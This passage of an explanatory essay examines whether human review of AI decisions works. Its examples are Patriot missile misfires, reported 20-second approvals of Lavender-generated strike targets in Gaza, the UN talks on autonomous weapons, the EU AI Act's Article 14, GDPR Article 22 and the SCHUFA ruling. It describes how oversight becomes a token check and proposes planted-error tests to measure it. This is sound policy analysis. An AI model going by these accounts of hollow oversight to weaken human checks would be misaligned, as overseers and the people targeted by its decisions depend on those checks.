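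A person chose to fire, and the crew understood the weapon's effects in the sense that they knew the missile would destroy whatever it hit. But they didn't know how easily an ordinary aircraft could trigger the symbol, and they had almost no independent way to check the symbol in the short time available. They also had a strong reason to believe it, because ignoring a real incoming missile could have killed them.

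The F/A-18 incident involved a different misunderstanding. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready but didn't order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew could have prevented this without knowing how the radar worked, but someone had to remember that the system would fire on its own.

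The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also noted that there were many chances for error, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. The Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but they had few real targets. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, counted 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. By that count, 18% of the decisions to engage were wrong.

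The board recommended involving operators more and giving them more control. Hawley's later work suggests that this isn't enough without much better training, because an operator who has learned only the routine can't tell when the system has misread an unusual situation. Bainbridge made the same point about control rooms 20 years before the war.

### Twenty seconds for each target

In the Patriot incidents, the crews had to decide quickly because they thought a missile was coming. Military planners who choose targets for an air strike usually have more time, but they may not use it.

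In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, and said a person contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

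The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. These rules don't contradict the officers' account of what happened in practice, but a handful of unnamed sources can't show how common such short reviews were.

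If the officers' account is right, the review removed very few errors. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who checks only the target's sex rejects those 20 and approves the other 980, 80 of whom are not militants. This reduces the share of wrong targets from 10% to 8.2%. Spending an hour on each target would reduce it further only if officers used the time to look for evidence about whether each man was a militant.

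### When the system chooses the evidence

An officer planning an air strike may understand the weapon's effects well, including how large the blast will be and how many families live in the building, but not know whether the man inside is a militant. Horowitz and Scharre require operators to know enough about the target, but their three requirements don't specify where that knowledge comes from.

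Suppose an AI system recommends a man as a target because his phone called a militant commander's phone four times in a month. The system shows an officer the calls, and the officer confirms that they took place. The man is the commander's landlord. Bank records would show the rent, but the system hasn't displayed them. The officer has read the evidence carefully and understood it, but has approved the wrong target. More time would help only if the officer could search the original intelligence and knew enough about the area to consider that the man might be a landlord.

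Understanding the likely effects is therefore enough only when people can learn about the target independently of the system. In a study by Jain and colleagues, fact-checkers did better with quotations than with the AI's verdict, but they were checking claims against public sources. An intelligence officer may have no source besides the system, and the person under suspicion has no chance to reply.

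Armies could measure how serious this problem is. They could add people they know are not militants to the list of suggested targets, block any strike on them, and count how many of them the officers approve. They could also have separate analysts assess a sample of targets using the original intelligence, without seeing the system's recommendations.

Such tests matter more in war than in many other fields because mistakes may never be discovered. After the Patriot incidents, the British and American forces knew at once that they had lost aircraft. But when a strike kills a man the system misidentified, the attacker may record him as a militant.

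The number of targets can also grow quickly. On the first day of the American war with Iran, a chatbot made by Anthropic helped the US military find almost 1,000 targets, according to IANS, which cites The Washington Post. That is about one every 86 seconds. About 42 analysts working around the clock could still have given each target an hour, so the pace alone doesn't show that anyone approved targets without thinking. A large military can supply that many people, but commanders have to decide that the checking is worth the analysts' time.

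### What the UN text kept and lost

The rolling text of December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under it, a person would assess whether an attack was lawful. Users would have to be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of attacks. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and people would be able to deactivate it in time. The draft also recommended training, understandable controls and measures against automation bias.

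The term "context-appropriate" left room for control at a distance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair of the talks asked whether it meant people could sometimes exercise control before the weapon selected a target. The ICRC's limits work this way, since a user sets the area and duration in advance. How well the user controls such a weapon depends on what they knew at launch.

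By July 2026, the draft also required autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their operation to be traceable and explainable. The experts adopted their final report on September 4 without those requirements. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. IANS reports that the two countries also removed a provision requiring people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

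The chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the report still requires control and human judgement. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he added that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. So the report still requires people to understand effects, but it no longer includes the provisions that would have helped them check how a system had reached its choice. The removed provision on reviewing targets came closest to addressing the problem that the Israeli officers described. But a system that only recommends targets to a person doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't carry out the attack.

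The wording also changed. In December, the draft referred to "human judgement and control", but in a United Nations transcript of the last day of the September session, Türkiye's delegate discusses "control and human judgment". In that order, only the judgement clearly has to be human. Human Rights Watch nevertheless reads the final report as affirming human control.

### The decision of November 21, 2026

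The treaty's members then had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

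Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

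The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to write the rules, and states will decide only after that whether to make them binding. States have also not settled what the rules will prohibit or how much human control they will require. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the decision and again called for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

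### Too vague to bind anyone?

Critics have long objected that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide practice. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, observed in 2016 that the phrase had broad support but no consensus on what it required. An army whose officers spend an hour reviewing each target and one whose officers spend 20 seconds could both claim to exercise meaningful control. The alternative terms "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" have the same weakness.

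Supporters reply that the vagueness made agreement possible. States that couldn't have agreed on a time limit or a list of permitted targets could agree that human control mattered, and then discuss what it involved. Article 36 offered the phrase as a starting point for that discussion. Vague legal terms often become clearer through use. Generations of court decisions on "reasonable care", for example, have given drivers and doctors a fairly good idea of what it requires. Crootof suggests that the existing laws of war can set a minimum for meaningful control, since an attacker must already distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to spare civilians.

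The drafting history partly supports this reply, since a broad principle had grown into a page of fairly specific measures by December 2025. But courts can make a vague standard precise because they hear cases and publish decisions, whereas armies usually assess their own weapons and keep the evidence secret. Few outsiders can therefore test whether an officer's control was meaningful.

States can also easily accept a vague principle without changing anything. On the last day of the experts' September session, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and didn't require constant direct control of a weapon. The following week, at a meeting to prepare for the November conference, Russia said that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, but that each state should choose the form of that control.

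The experts could make the standard more precise without agreeing on an adjective. They could restore the requirement that people review targets identified by AI, and specify that reviewers must have access to the original intelligence and enough time to use it. They could also require armies to test whether reviewers catch planted errors. Russia or the United States could block any of these proposals, as they did in September.

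## Legal duties of human oversight in Europe

The European Union has written human oversight into law for many civilian uses of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act sets out what people overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do. The category covers certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

### What overseers must be able to do

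Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things overseers must be able to do. The examples here use a hypothetical AI that ranks job applicants.

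| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it has started ranking everyone over 50 near the bottom |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember how tempting it is to accept a high ranking |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of success or a place in the top fifth |
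| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the system rejected |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt the ranking without losing any applications |

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need less than a complex one. Point (a) requires the overseer to know what the system does well and badly, but not to understand each result, such as why it put one applicant above another. Campaigners call for a similar functional understanding from people who operate autonomous weapons.

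A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. As with the two physicians in Utah's acne pilot, the second check helps most if the two people make mistakes independently. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

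Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

### A later start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but a few days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

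The rules do not apply to systems already in use before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), did not change the wording of Article 14. But it lets the Commission limit the oversight requirements for AI in some products if other EU rules protect people at least as well. The law also requires companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The comprehension audits proposed for AI companies would demand much more, stopping a release if staff couldn't explain their work.

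### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must generally be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

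A decision with real human involvement falls outside the ban on "solely" automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to add a human to the process. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered how far this exclusion extends in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the woman her score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

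The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain it. The agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

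Under the judgment, national law can still authorise credit scores with suitable safeguards, but an agency can't avoid the rule just because someone else takes the final step. The judgment also focuses on how much the score influences the decision, which is a practical but incomplete test. A bank clerk who almost always follows the score may be deferring to it, or may be checking carefully and finding it right. A clerk who overturned a fifth of refusals at random would have plenty of influence but catch hardly any errors.

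### More than a token gesture

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Spain's data protection agency turns this into a more detailed test in the AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. It asks whether reviewers have:

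- the authority to change the outcome;
- the training to assess both the decision and the system;
- the independence to disagree, without pressure from an employer that has invested in the system;
- the information, tools and time to do the job, at a point when they can still prevent the effect.

The agency gives the example of someone who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute for eight hours. An inspector could discover this workload from staffing records without reading the reports.

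By these criteria, the 20-second target reviews that Israeli officers described would be a formality. But a reviewer could meet every criterion, with the authority, training and time to catch errors, and still approve wrong decisions as readily as right ones.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) try to define what would make oversight effective, given its purpose of reducing risk. They argue that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would prevent it (causal power), the person knows about that action and when to take it (epistemic access), can carry it out (self-control), and wants to (fitting intentions).

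Suppose an AI flags a housing benefit claim as probably fraudulent, and a benefits officer decides whether to stop the payments. (Whether the AI Act would treat such a tool as high-risk depends on exactly what it does.)

| Condition | The officer meets it if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Rejecting the flag keeps the payments going | Payments stop before the officer sees the case |
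| Epistemic access | The officer can find out enough to tell whether the flag is wrong | The officer sees only a risk score |
| Self-control | The officer can concentrate and act on a decision | The officer is exhausted after 150 flags that day |
| Fitting intentions | The officer wants to protect honest claimants as well as public money | The officer gets a bonus for every claim stopped |

Points (d) and (e) of Article 14 mostly concern causal power and self-control, while (a) and (c) concern epistemic access. The Act has little that corresponds to fitting intentions. It regulates what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input. If the fraud flag is based on another person's bank records, an officer who fully understands the score will still miss the mistake.

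The conditions are matters of degree, and some measures help with one while harming another. Making officers explain their decisions may encourage them to look more carefully. But if they have to file a report only when they reject a flag, they have a reason to accept it.

### A flag the officer can't assess

If the AI reports that the claimant has a second job, the officer can verify this with the employer or tax records without needing to know how the AI found the job. Sterz and colleagues likewise require only enough knowledge to reduce the risk.

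Now suppose the AI infers that the claimant has undeclared cash income by comparing thousands of weak signals in their spending and travel with those of two million other people. The officer sees a list of the strongest signals, including unusually low spending on food, which might mean the claimant buys food with cash or that a relative cooks for them. The claimant denies having any cash income, as either an honest or a dishonest person would, and cash leaves no record to check.

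The officer can still reject the flag, is well rested and wants to be fair. Only epistemic access has failed, but without it the other three conditions are of little use. Suppose the AI flags 300 such claims and 60 of the claimants are honest. If the officer approves 95% of flags whether or not the claimant is honest, 57 honest people lose their payments.

This officer could arguably pass all five points of Article 14. The officer may know that a fifth of flags are wrong, be aware of automation bias, read the score correctly, and have the power to override or stop the system, yet still not know which flags are wrong. The better reading is that people can't "effectively" oversee such a system, so it breaks the general requirement at the start of the article, but this depends on someone showing that the reviews don't work.

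### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and compared what they expected of human overseers with research on what people can do. In that research, people often failed to notice an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes overrode it when it was right. Green concluded that most of the policies relied on abilities people don't have.

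He argues that this does two kinds of harm. The promise of human review makes a flawed system seem acceptable, so a government may adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. And when the tool makes a mistake, blame shifts from the agency that bought it and the company that built it to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

The benefits officer illustrates the second harm. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The officer lacked epistemic access, so by this standard isn't responsible for cutting off the 57 honest claimants, even though the officer's name is on all 57 decisions.

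Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way it proposes. The public could then review that case, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval. For the fraud tool, the agency might give officers 200 old flags, half of which investigators had found to be right and half wrong, and see whether the officers rejected more of the wrong ones.

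Such a trial would take little effort compared with the harm of wrongly stopping people's benefits. But old cases with known answers were probably the easiest to investigate, so officers might do worse on harder ones, such as flags about cash income. A failed trial would show that the agency can't use the officers' review as a reason to trust the tool. It wouldn't prove that the agency should do without the AI, because officers working alone might wrongly accuse even more people.

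### Better reviews and oversight by institutions

Sterz and colleagues agree that evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they warn against dismissing oversight altogether. They cite a study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) of workers who screened calls to a child abuse hotline in the United States with help from a risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and workers were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the benefits officer, they had independent evidence to draw on, including what the caller had told them about the family.

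*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so, and that some oversight may not be humanly possible. It responds by judging oversight on whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or combine their judgement with the AI's well enough to outperform either alone.

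The framework also divides the work of oversight within an organisation. Officers would check individual flags in real time. Developers or analysts would look for patterns across many cases and could retrain the system. Compliance staff would make sure the organisation followed the law, and could demand changes.

This overlaps with Green's own alternative, in which institutions take over much of the responsibility that policies now place on individual reviewers. An institution can learn things that no single officer could. For example, the benefits agency could choose 200 flagged claims at random and have specialists investigate each one for several weeks. If 40 of the claimants were honest, the agency would know that roughly 15% to 26% of its flags were wrong. It might also notice that many of the 40 lived with relatives, and correct the model.

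Nobody would have to understand how the AI weighs its thousands of signals, but the specialists must have another way to establish the truth. If even several weeks of investigation can't show whether someone has cash income, the institution is no better placed than the officer, despite having more staff. Knowing the average error rate also doesn't protect an honest claimant whose payments stop today, so the agency would still need a way for people to contest its decisions.

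### Whether the law requires evidence

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR do not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The SCHUFA judgment concerns how much influence a score has, not how well anyone reviews it. The Spanish agency comes closer, because it wants organisations to keep reviewing their decision process and to have assurances that reviewers are diligent. But a diligent officer can read every file and be unable to recognise a false flag.

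The AI Act could still lead to such a requirement. Providers must prepare technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including with the rule that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. A regulator could reasonably reject documentation that lacks test results. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14, and European standards bodies are supposed to provide the technical details.

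*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. A standard could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring deployers to test overseers with planted errors and report the results. A commentator on the heart-sound study recommended such tests for medicine.

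Even with a good standard, courts may have to decide what "effectively" means because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, following a standard creates only a presumption that a company has complied. Under the new timetable, courts will have no breach of Article 14 to judge before December 2027.
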